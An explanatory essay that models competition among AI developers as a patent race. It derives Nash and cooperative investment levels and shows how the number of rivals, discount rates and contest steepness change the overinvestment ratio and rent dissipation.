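# When competing AI developers overinvest: Nash and cooperative spending in a race for a winner-take-all prize

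## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence compete partly by spending on chips, data centers and researchers, each hoping to reach some very valuable capability first. Economists have studied contests of this kind for decades, often as races for patents, and a common result is that firms deciding separately spend more than they would if they decided together. Economists call the excess overinvestment. Whether firms overinvest, and by how much, depends on features of the race such as the number of rivals and how much the losers keep.

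*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the 2026 capital expenditure (capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips.

In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, the investor David Cahn asked whether a single company that controlled all of AI would build as fast as today's rivals do. He thought it would take its time, even if it knew for certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet. It would wait for some revenue, watch how liquid cooling systems perform, pick sites with good power and fiber lines, and avoid locking in several years of construction while chips and models keep changing. In Cahn's view, Microsoft, Amazon and Google build faster than that because each responds to the others' escalation. Since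 his hypothetical company is certain about AI, doubt about the technology cannot explain its slower pace. But this is one investor's guess, and checking it takes a model in which building faster costs more.

### Three standards for "too much"

In economics, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In an invented example, two AI firms, North and South, race to reach a certain capability. The first to reach it receives $600 billion, and the other receives nothing. Higher total spending makes it more likely that one of them succeeds, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. The chance is 47 percent if they spend $120 billion between them, 60 percent at $180 billion and 67 percent at $240 billion. (For total spending S in billions, up to 270, the chance is S/200 − S²/108,000.) Each firm's chance of winning is the chance that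 either firm succeeds, multiplied by its share of total spending. So if both spend $90 billion, each has a 30 percent chance of winning $600 billion. That chance is worth $180 billion on average, which leaves an expected profit of $90 billion.

The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars, North's first.

| | South spends 60 | South spends 90 | South spends 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North spends 60** | 80, 80 | 70, 105 | 60, 120 |
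| **North spends 90** | 105, 70 | 90, 90 | 75, 100 |
| **North spends 120** | 120, 60 | 100, 75 | 80, 80 |

In this example, North earns the most by spending 120, whatever South spends, and the same is true for South. If both spend 120, North's profit is 80, and it would fall to 75 if North cut its spending to 90 or raised it to 150. Both firms spending 120 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The *Nash level* is the investment at which no firm gains by changing its own spending while its rivals' spending stays fixed.

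The *cooperative level* is the common investment that maximizes the firms' combined profit. Here it is $90 billion each, which yields a combined profit of $180 billion, compared with $160 billion at the Nash level. A single owner of both firms would choose the cooperative level, so it is the standard behind Cahn's thought experiment. The *overinvestment ratio* is Nash investment per firm divided by cooperative investment per firm, which here is 120/90, or about 1.33.

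The gap comes from *business stealing*, the part of a firm's gain that is only a loss to its rivals. If both firms are spending $90 billion and North spends one more dollar, North's expected winnings rise by $1.50, but the two firms' combined winnings rise by only $1.00. The other 50 cents is business stealing. North has no reason to subtract it, so North keeps spending, and South does the same, until both reach $120 billion. At that point, the last dollar earns the firm that spends it exactly one dollar and adds 33 cents to the combined winnings. The *marginal-return ratio* is what one more dollar earns the firm that spends it, divided by what that dollar adds for the firms together, when they spend equal amounts. At the cooperative level of $90 billion each, it is 1.5. It need not equal the overinvestment ratio, because how far firms overshoot also depends on how quickly the returns to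 spending diminish.

So far the analysis has counted only the two firms. The *socially efficient level* is the investment that maximizes total benefit to everyone, including customers and bystanders. Suppose that success brings other people a net benefit of $300 billion on top of the winner's $600 billion. The efficient level is then $105 billion each, between the cooperative and Nash levels, and total benefit is the same ($360 billion) whether the firms cooperate or race. If success instead costs other people $300 billion, the efficient level drops to $45 billion each, and even cooperating firms spend twice that. Firms can therefore spend more than is best for them jointly but too little, or about the right amount, for society.

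Published estimates use different standards. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models AI developers in a contest where the winners take most of the reward. It estimates that they invest around 1.5 times the socially efficient level, and around three times that level where demand responds less to price. These figures are not overinvestment ratios in the sense above. A BIS report that Fortune (2026) described the month before comes closer to the cooperative standard, because its economists tracked the whole sector's payoffs minus its investment.

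### Time, chance and the prize

North and South spend once and learn the result immediately. A real race takes years, and money that comes later is worth less today. The *discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which a firm marks down future money, and the *present value* is what that money is worth after the markdown. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that investors require 15 percent a year on AI capital. At that rate, $100 billion due in five years has a present value of 100/1.15⁵, or about $50 billion. At 5 percent, its present value would be about $78 billion.

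Nobody knows when a race will end, so models treat the timing as random. The *arrival rate* is the chance per year that a firm reaches the prize, given that nobody has reached it yet. It is written h(x) because it depends on the firm's investment x. An arrival rate of 5 percent a year means an average wait of 1/0.05, or 20 years, but the actual wait varies widely. About half the time the prize comes within 14 years, and it may come in the first. Wachter and Wachter use the same method for the AI sector as a whole. They put the chance of a further jump in productivity, in the years after 2030, at roughly 4 percent a year, an average wait of 25 years.

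Discounting and arrival combine in a short formula. Let A be today's value of a claim on a prize V, for a firm that has no rivals and keeps its arrival rate at h. Leave aside what the firm pays to keep it there. Over a year the claim has to earn the discount rate, rA. What it earns on average is the chance h of exchanging A for V, which comes to h(V − A). Setting the two equal gives

A = hV / (h + r).

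With V at $600 billion, h at 5 percent and r at 15 percent, the claim is worth $150 billion. The same $600 billion promised for a fixed date 20 years away would be worth only about $37 billion. The claim is worth more because the prize might arrive early, and spending makes early arrival more likely. Raising h from 5 to 6 percent adds about $21 billion to the claim, so even a firm without rivals has a reason to hurry, and the dispute is over how much rivals add to that reason.

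A prize is *winner-take-all* if the first firm to reach it receives everything. More generally, the *loser's share* is what each losing firm receives as a fraction of what the winner receives. For North and South it is zero. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI capability at which the payoff jumps instead of rising smoothly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, includes such a threshold in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a discontinuous change that brings payoffs materially different from those of existing AI. The *option value of the threshold* is the extra value an investment has because it might lead past the threshold to the higher payoff.

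In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater risk (Fortune, 2025). He was reasoning about a threshold, superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people. If reaching it took three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be "out of position". A firm with rivals might lose the prize by making this mistake, while a sole owner of AI would lose two years of income.

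### Why the prisoner's dilemma is too coarse

Commentators often describe AI spending as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. The consultancy KPMG (2025) applied the label to the companies that run the largest data centers, arguing that each probably fears that underspending would give a rival a permanent lead in AGI.

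This is partly right. If we remove 60 from the table above, so that the firms can choose only 90 or 120, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose 120 but would prefer that both had chosen 90. If we remove 120 instead, both choose 90, which is also best for them jointly, so there is no dilemma. If we remove 90, both choose 120 and end with a profit of 80, the same as if both had stayed at 60. The underlying race is the same in all three cases. Whether it counts as a dilemma depends on which two amounts the modeler happens to include, and the size of any excess is the difference between them.

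Abraham and colleagues work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated program. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. A country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16, so a cost of 10 produces a dilemma. A cost of 20 produces a coordination game, in which both staying at baseline is also stable, provided that each country expects the other to do so.

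That condition is useful for RAND's question, which is about danger, but it does not apply well to wasted money. The one-shot game includes no spending cost for acceleration. All the harm comes from the shared risk, so if c were zero, two accelerating countries would end up exactly as well off as two patient ones. And since "accelerated" is a single fixed option, the model cannot distinguish a race that raises spending by a tenth from one that triples it.

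When firms can choose among many spending amounts, whether they overspend also depends on how the prize is divided. Suppose that North and South still compete for $600 billion in all, but the winner now receives $450 billion and the loser $150 billion. Each firm then gains less by raising its chance of winning at the other's expense, and the Nash level falls to $90 billion, the same as the cooperative level. If they split the money more evenly than that, both firms spend too little, because each pays the whole cost of its own effort while much of the benefit goes to its rival.

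### Two explanations for high spending

One explanation of the AI build-out is that rivalry makes the firms overspend. Wachter and Wachter raise this as a possible flaw in their own estimates, citing the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who in 1980 analyzed research races with winner-take-all payoffs. Each firm in such a race invests as if it might capture a disproportionate share of the market, and total investment exceeds the cooperative optimum. Each firm's plan can look sensible on its own, but the plans cannot all succeed. Cahn adds that scarce inputs intensify the competition, because any land, power and labor one company passes up will go to another. He allows that overbuilding may be perfectly rational as a defense.

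The other explanation is that spending is high because the expected return is high, and would be even without rivals. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, argued in his April 2026 letter to shareholders that the company was not spending about $200 billion in a year "on a hunch". He wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the new capacity, including more than $100 billion from OpenAI, and that Amazon's cloud business still could not meet all the demand. These reasons don't depend on a race, but the same letter calls the market a "land rush" and says that Amazon is investing to be "the meaningful leader", so Jassy's own account includes some rivalry.

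*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents the boldest version of this view. In its simulations of the world economy, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, many times what anyone spent. The model leaves out market power and imperfect competition, so a race cannot explain that figure. The gain comes from automating work for which the world pays around $50 trillion a year. If this is even roughly right, Cahn's sole owner should invest quickly. Potlogea and Ho do not take the number literally, and they say that the model may be missing something investors can see. In the model, the value of investment depends on the consumption it makes possible, so the best level is nearer to the socially efficient level than to the one that maximizes joint profit.

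Both explanations can be true of the same firms, though people often present them as alternatives. North and South spend $240 billion between them. A single owner would spend $180 billion, because the prize justifies that much spending even without a rival, and rivalry accounts for the remaining $60 billion. An observer who saw only the total could not tell how much of it was due to rivalry.

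## Deriving the Nash and cooperative levels in the basic race

To separate the spending that the prize justifies from the spending that rivalry adds, we need a model in which firms can choose any amount and the race lasts for years. Economists built the standard models around 1980 with patents in mind. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analyzed identical firms that compete for an innovation and pay for their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply, kept most of the setup but had firms keep paying until the race ends. Firms overinvest in both versions, though in the second only under a certain condition.

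There are N firms. Each spends x, which gives it an arrival rate h(x), and the first to succeed takes the whole prize V. The symbol h′ stands for the increase in the arrival rate from one more dollar. Returns diminish, so h′ falls as x grows. (Loury defines V as a yearly income, so his V/r is the V used here.)

If the firms' luck is independent, their arrival rates add up. A firm with a rate of 5 percent a year and a rival with 3 percent have a combined rate of 8 percent, and the firm with the higher rate wins with probability 5/8. North and South's chances were divided the same way, but in proportion to dollars instead of arrival rates.

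### Paying up front

In Loury's version each firm pays once, at the start. Let A be the value of firm i's place in the race after it has paid, and let H be the sum of all the arrival rates. Over a year, the firm has a chance hᵢ of exchanging A for V, and a chance H − hᵢ of losing A because a rival gets there first. As before, the average gain over a year has to equal rA, so hᵢ(V − A) − (H − hᵢ)A = rA. Solving for A and subtracting the cost gives the firm's expected profit:

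V hᵢ / (r + H) − xᵢ.

With no rivals, the first term reduces to hV/(h + r), a sole firm's claim. Each rival's arrival rate adds to r in the denominator, so for any one firm, a rival that may win at any moment has much the same effect as a higher discount rate.

Now suppose that firm i spends one more dollar while its rivals' spending stays fixed. Its own arrival rate rises by h′, which raises both the numerator and the denominator, and its expected winnings rise by V h′(r + H − hᵢ)/(r + H)². The firm keeps adding dollars until the last one earns exactly a dollar. Since the firms are identical, they can all stop at the same x, where H = Nh. The Nash condition is

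V h′ (r + (N − 1)h) / (r + Nh)² = 1.

If the firms decide together, they don't care which of them wins. Their combined profit is V·Nh/(r + Nh) − Nx, and it is highest where

V h′ r / (r + Nh)² = 1.

The two conditions differ in a single factor. V h′ is the prize multiplied by the extra chance per year that the dollar buys, and the squared denominator reduces this gain because the firms already expect the prize at some point. What remains is r in the cooperative condition and r + (N − 1)h in the Nash condition. For the firms together, the only benefit of speed is that the same prize comes sooner, and r determines how much that is worth. If they did not discount the future at all, they would have no reason to hurry. A single firm also gains by taking the prize from its rivals, who would otherwise reach it at the rate (N − 1)h. Dividing one factor by the other gives the marginal-return ratio:

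(r + (N − 1)h) / r = 1 + (N − 1)h/r.

The 1 is the benefit of earlier arrival, which the firm and the group both count. The second term is business stealing. Changing the number of rivals or the discount rate changes this term directly and also changes h, because the firms adjust their spending.

As with North and South, the last dollar spent at the Nash level adds less than a dollar to combined winnings, so the left side of the cooperative condition is below 1. That side falls as x rises, because h′ gets smaller and h gets larger, so the firms must spend less to bring it up to 1. The cooperative level is therefore below the Nash level for any h with diminishing returns.

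Lee and Wilde summarize Loury as concluding that each firm invests "more than is socially optimal" when the number of firms is fixed. That wording is right only if the prize equals the innovation's full value to society. Otherwise, the result is that each firm invests more than the cooperative level.

With a fixed number of firms, each one spends too much, but this can change when new firms can enter. Castañeda Sabido (1994), in *R & D Investment in Strategic Settings*, a survey of patent races, reports that in Loury's model each firm makes *less* effort than is socially desirable. That result compares a market in which firms enter until expected profit falls to zero with the outcome a planner would pick if the planner could also choose the number of laboratories. The market ends up with too many laboratories, each of them too small.

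### A race for $100 billion

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 billion, with a discount rate of 10 percent. Each firm's arrival rate is h(x) = 0.02√x, with x in billions of dollars. Spending $1 billion gives a firm a 2 percent chance of success per year and spending $4 billion gives it 4 percent, so doubling the chance takes four times the money. The derivative is h′(x) = 0.01/√x.

Putting these numbers into the cooperative condition gives

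√x (0.1 + 0.04√x)² = 0.1.

The solution is √x = 2.5, so each firm spends $6.25 billion. Each then has an arrival rate of 5 percent a year, and the average wait until one of them succeeds is 10 years. Their combined claim on the prize is worth 100 × 0.10/0.20, or $50 billion. Subtracting their combined spending of $12.5 billion leaves a profit of $37.5 billion.

For the Nash level, the right side of the equation becomes 0.1 + 0.02√x. Solving for √x gives about 3.17, so each firm spends about $10.1 billion. The overinvestment ratio is about 1.6. The average wait falls to just under 8 years and combined profit to about $35.8 billion.

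The table shows what happens at these and other levels of spending.

| Spending per firm ($ billion) | Combined profit ($ billion) | What one more dollar earns the firm that spends it | What that dollar adds to combined winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.4 | $2.16 | $1.54 |
| 6.25 (cooperative) | 37.5 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 8 | 37.1 | $1.22 | $0.78 |
| 10.1 (Nash) | 35.8 | $1.00 | $0.61 |
| 16 | 29.5 | $0.67 | $0.37 |
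| 25 | 16.7 | $0.44 | $0.22 |

The firms spend about 60 percent more than they would if they cooperated, but this reduces their profit by less than 5 percent. The loss is small because the extra spending brings the prize forward by about two years on average. Together the firms spend an extra $7.6 billion, which raises the value of their combined claim by $5.9 billion, so they lose about $1.7 billion.

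The loss is also small because the curve of combined profit is almost flat near the cooperative level, so the first dollars of overspending return nearly a full dollar each. The total loss grows roughly with the square of the overspending. Halfway between the cooperative and Nash levels, at about $8.2 billion each, the firms would lose only about $0.5 billion. At $25 billion each they would lose more than half their profit, but no firm would choose to spend that much, because its last dollar would return only 44 cents.

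So a ratio of 1.6 does not mean that the firms waste all their spending above the cooperative level, and a larger ratio does not always mean a larger loss. North and South had a ratio of only 1.33, yet racing cost them 11 percent of their combined profit. They spent an extra $60 billion, a third of the profit they could have made by cooperating, and earned back only $40 billion of it. In the present example, the extra spending is a fifth of the cooperative profit, and the firms earn back more than three quarters of that spending, so they lose less than 5 percent of the cooperative profit. Both pairs have a marginal-return ratio of 1.5 at the cooperative level, so the strength of the incentive to overspend does not determine how much the firms lose.

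### Paying until someone wins

Which version fits depends on what the firms are buying. Castañeda Sabido considers the up-front version more representative where research mainly involves fixed costs, such as laboratories and sophisticated equipment. Researchers' salaries are closer to Lee and Wilde's version, because a firm can stop paying them when the race ends. AI developers have both kinds of cost. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, modeled a race in which each firm buys equipment at the outset and pays researchers until somebody succeeds, but the model did not yield definite results.

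In Lee and Wilde's version, x is spending per year. (They also allow a fixed entry fee, which is left out here.) The value of a firm's place in the race now has to cover this yearly cost, so the equation from the first version becomes rA = hᵢ(V − A) − (H − hᵢ)A − xᵢ. Solving it gives the firm's expected profit:

A = (V hᵢ − xᵢ) / (r + H).

Raising spending by a dollar a year adds V h′ − 1 to the numerator and h′ to the denominator. The firm has reached its best level when

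(V h′ − 1)(r + H) = h′(V hᵢ − xᵢ).

With equal spending, this rearranges to the Nash condition:

h′ [V(r + (N − 1)h) + x] = r + Nh.

The combined profit is N(Vh − x)/(r + Nh), and the same steps give the cooperative condition:

h′ [rV + Nx] = r + Nh.

The brackets contain the value of speed. For the firms together, finishing sooner brings the prize forward, which is the term rV, and it also ends the spending of all N firms, which is Nx. A single firm counts the earlier prize as well, but it adds the chance of taking the prize from its rivals, worth (N − 1)hV, and it counts the saving on only its own spending. It ignores the (N − 1)x that its rivals save when the race is over. The Nash bracket therefore exceeds the cooperative bracket by

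(N − 1)(hV − x).

Each firm wins hV a year on average and spends x, so racing is profitable exactly when hV − x is positive. In that case, the Nash level is higher than the cooperative level. If racing only broke even, a firm beaten by a rival would lose nothing, because its lost chance at the prize would be worth just what it saved by no longer competing. In Loury's version, a beaten firm saves nothing because it has already paid, so overinvestment there does not depend on this condition.

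In practice the condition is weak. A firm that can stay out for free will not race at a loss. If returns diminish from the first dollar, the average dollar buys more speed than the last one, so each firm earns a positive profit at the Nash level.

*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives a more general result for two firms, which is that each makes more effort than it would under collusion if and only if its place in the race is worth more than the loser's payoff. When the loser gets nothing, this is the same condition as above. In the paper's winner-take-all example, with a prize of 0.23 and a discount rate of 5 percent, competing firms each choose an arrival rate of 16.7 percent a year, compared with 8.5 percent for colluding firms. Competition lowers combined profit by about 12 percent, from 0.1455 to 0.1282.

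In that example, the competing firms' effort is just under twice that of the colluding firms. Effort there means the arrival rate, and cost rises with its square, so the competing firms spend about 3.8 times as much per year. Comparing ratios across this literature therefore requires checking whether each one measures effort or spending.

In Lee and Wilde's version, x is paid every year rather than up front, so the research technology 0.02√x has to be adjusted for a comparison with the $100 billion race. Using h(x) = 0.0387√x gives cooperating firms the same 5 percent arrival rate as before. Each firm then spends $1.67 billion a year under cooperation and $2.63 billion at the Nash level. The ratio is 1.58, close to the 1.61 of the up-front version, and combined profit falls from $33.3 billion under cooperation to $32.4 billion at the Nash level.

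However, the race ends sooner when the firms spend more. Over the whole race, each firm's expected spending has a present value of $8.3 billion under cooperation and $11.7 billion at the Nash level, a ratio of only 1.4. Yearly figures therefore overstate how much more the firms will spend in total at the Nash level.

So far each firm has picked one rate of spending and kept to it. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their spending over time and found that it rises as the race goes on. Vickers attributed the rise to the race having a final date and to firms discounting their costs but not the prize, which makes the prize more attractive relative to the cost of pursuing it as time passes. When he removed both features, spending became constant and matched Lee and Wilde's solution for the same cost function, because a year without success leaves the firms where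 they started and gives them no reason to change their plans.

### What the firms have in common, and what they don't

The derivations assume that the firms are identical, so one equation describes them all. If the firms differ, so do their marginal-return ratios. For firm i in the up-front version, the ratio is 1 + (H − hᵢ)/r, which depends on the rivals' arrival rates but not on the firm's own. Suppose a leader has an arrival rate of 8 percent and a smaller rival has 2 percent, with a discount rate of 10 percent. The ratio is 1.2 for the leader and 1.8 for the smaller firm. Business stealing makes up more of the smaller firm's gain from an extra dollar because the leader has a greater chance of winning that the smaller firm can take.

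*Independent luck* means that one firm's failure so far does not make the other's success less likely. This independence makes a second laboratory so useful in the $100 billion race. An owner of both laboratories who closed one would do best to spend about $12.1 billion on the other, earning about $28.9 billion. That is less than the two firms' combined earnings even when they race each other. But if both laboratories were certain to succeed or fail together, the second would not raise the chance of success.

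Vickers studied the cases in between. Without discounting, he found that firms spend more as their luck becomes more closely linked, because a slight advantage in effort then has a larger effect on who wins. With discounting, a closer link could raise or lower spending in one version of his model, because it also delays the prize. AI developers that train similar models by similar methods probably share some of their luck, so the independent case may exaggerate what a second developer contributes.

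The assumption that firms have no memory of past effort seems furthest from AI development. A firm's chance of success this year depends only on its chosen spending, and five years of failed research leave it no closer to the prize. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that accumulated knowledge is therefore worth nothing to the firms. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* denies that such a contest is a race, since nobody can pull ahead. Developers do build on their earlier models, and when progress accumulates, a firm that has fallen behind may behave quite differently from the leader.

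Finally, the prize is *fixed*. It is worth V to whichever firm wins, no matter how late the win comes or how much the firms have spent, and the losers keep nothing. In practice, a data center can earn money even if its owner never reaches the capability threshold, provided customers have already committed to its capacity, as Amazon reports they have for part of its capacity. When the up-front version is applied to capex, x should therefore include only the cost that the firm cannot recover without winning, which may be much less than the figure in its accounts.

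## How the number of rivals and the discount rate change the ratio

In the $100 billion race, two firms with a discount rate of 10 percent spend about 1.6 times as much as they would if they cooperated. As the marginal-return ratio, 1 + (N − 1)h/r, suggests, this excess grows with the number of firms N and shrinks as the discount rate r rises. The amount firms spend is less predictable, and people who disagree about whether competition raises it are sometimes measuring different things.

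### Adding rivals

The table changes only the number of firms in the up-front version of the race. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Firms | Cooperative spending per firm | Nash spending per firm | Total Nash spending | Overinvestment ratio | Combined profit lost by racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
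| 4 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 28.2 | 2.3 | 14% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 34.8 | 3.1 | 22% |

When the number of firms rises from two to four, each firm spends 30 percent less, but total spending rises by 40 percent and the ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.3. Someone who saw only one company cut its budget after two rivals entered might conclude that the race had slowed, even though the excess spending had grown.

The ratio rises as rivals are added because cooperating firms would cut spending per laboratory much more than racing firms do. A single owner would spend a total of $12.5 billion on two laboratories and $12.2 billion on four, so each laboratory's budget would fall by about half. Racing firms cut theirs by less than a third, because each new rival is also another firm to take the prize from.

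In this example, combined profit at the Nash level rises from $35.8 billion with two firms to $39.8 billion with four, because four laboratories with independent chances of success find the prize sooner than two. But four cooperating firms would make $46.1 billion, so racing wastes a larger share of the potential profit with four firms than with two.

The analysis so far assumes that each new firm is a new laboratory whose arrival rate adds to the rest. Müller and Upmann (2026) drop this assumption in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*. A firm might also run several projects at once. In Sah and Stiglitz's model of such firms, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the number of projects and the effort spent on each do not depend on the number of firms. The effect of N therefore comes partly from having more laboratories, and a merger that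 kept every laboratory open would not simply reverse it.

### Why Loury and Lee and Wilde disagree

Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of firms rises, while Lee and Wilde found that each spends more. The results differ because Loury's model has firms commit a fixed sum at the start, whereas in Lee and Wilde's model they keep spending until one of them wins.

A dollar paid up front buys a slightly higher chance of success in every year until the race ends. Adding rivals raises the value of that dollar because a rival is more likely to take the prize if the firm doesn't, but it also lowers the value because the race ends sooner and the extra chance lasts for less time. The second effect is stronger unless the firm's own arrival rate exceeds the discount rate plus the combined arrival rate of all its rivals. Identical firms can never meet that condition, so each spends less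 as rivals are added. A dominant firm could meet it. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a leader with an arrival rate of 8 percent would spend more in response to a small increase in effort by its only rival, whose arrival rate is 2 percent.

When firms pay as they go, a dollar buys a higher chance of success this year only. Winning means exchanging a place in the race, worth A, for the prize V, so the firm spends until

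h′(V − A) = 1.

More rivals make A smaller, so winning brings a larger gain over carrying on, and the firm spends more to win. Doraszelski derives the same response for two firms, showing that a firm tries harder when its rival does, as long as the firm's place in the race is worth more than the loser's payoff.

In the pay-as-you-go version of the $100 billion race, going from two firms to four lowers A from $16.2 billion to $10.0 billion and raises each firm's spending from $2.6 billion to $3.0 billion a year. But the average wait falls from about 8 years to under 4, so the present value of each firm's expected spending over the whole race drops from $11.7 billion to $8.2 billion, in line with the direction of Loury's result. In this example, much of the disagreement is about whether to measure spending per year or over the whole race.

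In both versions, firms overspend and the ratio rises with N. In the pay-as-you-go version, it rises from 1.6 to 2.7 for yearly spending and from 1.4 to 1.9 for total spending over the race.

### Patience

Now keep two firms, return to up-front payment, and change the discount rate. Amounts are again in billions of dollars.

| Discount rate | Cooperative spending per firm | Nash spending per firm | Overinvestment ratio | Combined profit lost by racing |
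|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 16% |
| 2% | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.1 | 13% |
| 5% | 5.6 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 8% |
| 10% | 6.25 | 10.1 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 20% | 5.4 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | under 1% |

The ratio of Nash to cooperative spending approaches 1 as the discount rate r grows, because impatient firms would hurry even if they cooperated, and rivalry adds little to what they spend. As r approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Patient firms would go slowly if they cooperated, so cooperative spending goes to zero, but Nash spending approaches $12.5 billion because each competing firm still has to worry that a rival will win the prize first.

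In the table, cooperative spending rises and then falls as the discount rate r increases. A higher discount rate gives the firms a stronger reason to hurry, but it also reduces the present value of a prize still years away. The two effects balance when r equals the firms' combined arrival rate, which happens at exactly 10 percent in this example. At the Nash level, the second effect is always larger, so racing firms spend less as r rises.

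For AI, the choice of discount rate can matter as much as the number of rivals. With four firms, the ratio is about 3.2 at a discount rate of 5 percent and about 2.0 at Wachter and Wachter's 15 percent. But the ratio depends on h relative to r, not on r alone. A rate of 15 percent discounts heavily over 20 years but only lightly over two. If developers believe the threshold is close, they may behave like the patient firms at the top of the table even though their investors demand high returns.

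### The patient limit

With no discounting, a firm's expected winnings in the up-front race, V hᵢ/(r + H), become V hᵢ/H. The date of success no longer matters, so the firms compete only over who gets a prize that one of them will eventually win. If arrival rates are also proportional to spending, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. This is a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying for government favors. Economists call the prize in such a contest a rent, and its loss through competitive spending *rent dissipation*.

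Let X be total spending. One more dollar earns a firm V(X − x)/X², and setting this equal to 1 with N equal firms gives

x = V(N − 1)/N².

Total spending is then (N − 1)/N of the prize. Two firms competing for $100 billion spend $25 billion each and use up half of the prize. Four firms spend $18.75 billion each and use up three quarters. As in Loury's race, spending per firm falls as N grows, while the total rises. If the firms cooperated, they would want to spend almost nothing, because their spending only affects which of them wins. The overinvestment ratio is therefore unbounded even when the firms keep half the prize, so in a patient race the share of the prize they use up is more informative.

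The $100 billion race has diminishing returns, so a firm that spends twice as much as its rival has an arrival rate only 1.4 times as high. This lowers total spending in the patient limit. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the formula for contests in which a firm's odds depend on its spending raised to some power. With a power of one half, total spending is half what it would be if chances were proportional to spending. Two firms would therefore spend $25 billion in total, or $12.5 billion each, which is the value the Nash column was approaching. Corchón credits Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, with providing foundations for this kind of contest in patent races.

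The power measures how steeply a firm's odds rise with its spending. At a power of 1, spending twice as much as a rival gives odds of 2 to 1, and at a power of 2 it gives odds of 4 to 1. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) collects the results for steeper contests, in which firms' total expected spending can equal the value of the prize. The table shows total expected spending as a share of the prize.

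| Power | 2 firms | 4 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In steep contests, then, a second firm may be enough to do all the damage, and the number of rivals stops mattering.

### When the highest spender always wins

The steepest possible contest is an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest spender always wins and everyone pays. Neither firm can settle on a predictable amount. If both plan to spend the same, either can win outright by spending a little more. If one plans to spend more than the other, it can cut back until it is barely ahead. Once spending nears the value of the prize, the firm that is behind does better by spending nothing.

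Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that the firms have an equilibrium if they randomize their spending. Each firm spends no more than x with probability (x/V)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N − 1 rivals spend less than x is then x/V, so a firm that spends x wins x on average and breaks even on average whatever it spends. Each firm spends V/N on average, so total spending averages V, the whole prize, for any number of firms from two upward.

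With two firms and a $100 billion prize, each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and $100 billion. Half the time, their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize. An outsider might take this for a mania, although neither firm made a mistake given what it knew. With four firms, each spends less than $12.5 billion half the time but occasionally spends close to $100 billion.

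Two of Hillman and Samet's qualifications seem relevant to AI. Firms that dislike risk spend less, so they keep part of the prize. A minimum outlay also lowers spending. If competing for the $100 billion prize takes at least $50 billion, each of two firms stays out half the time, and their total spending averages $75 billion. But both stay out a quarter of the time, and then nobody wins the prize, so their combined winnings also average $75 billion and they still make no profit on average.

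The result does not depend on random spending. In *Search Contests* (2026), firms pay for one independent draw after another and stop when a result is good enough. With N firms, a cost of c per draw and a prize of W, each draw is good enough with probability Nc/W. Each firm therefore needs W/(Nc) draws on average, at a cost of W/N, so the firms' total spending again equals the prize on average. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending is always below the value of the prize when a contest consists of several separate battles, although the upper limit approaches the full prize as the minimum number of battles needed to win increases.

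AI development is probably well short of an all-pay auction, since a larger budget does not guarantee the better model. Recent models of AI races make similar assumptions. In the leading example of *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms share the prize according to a smooth formula. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also examines how the number of labs matters when racing endangers everyone. In its model, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. These assumptions concern technology and time and do not establish how steeply the odds rise with spending.

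### Who takes part

The analysis so far assumes that every firm maximizes expected profit. A team trying to build AGI may care more about being first, and so spend as much as it can without expecting to lose money.

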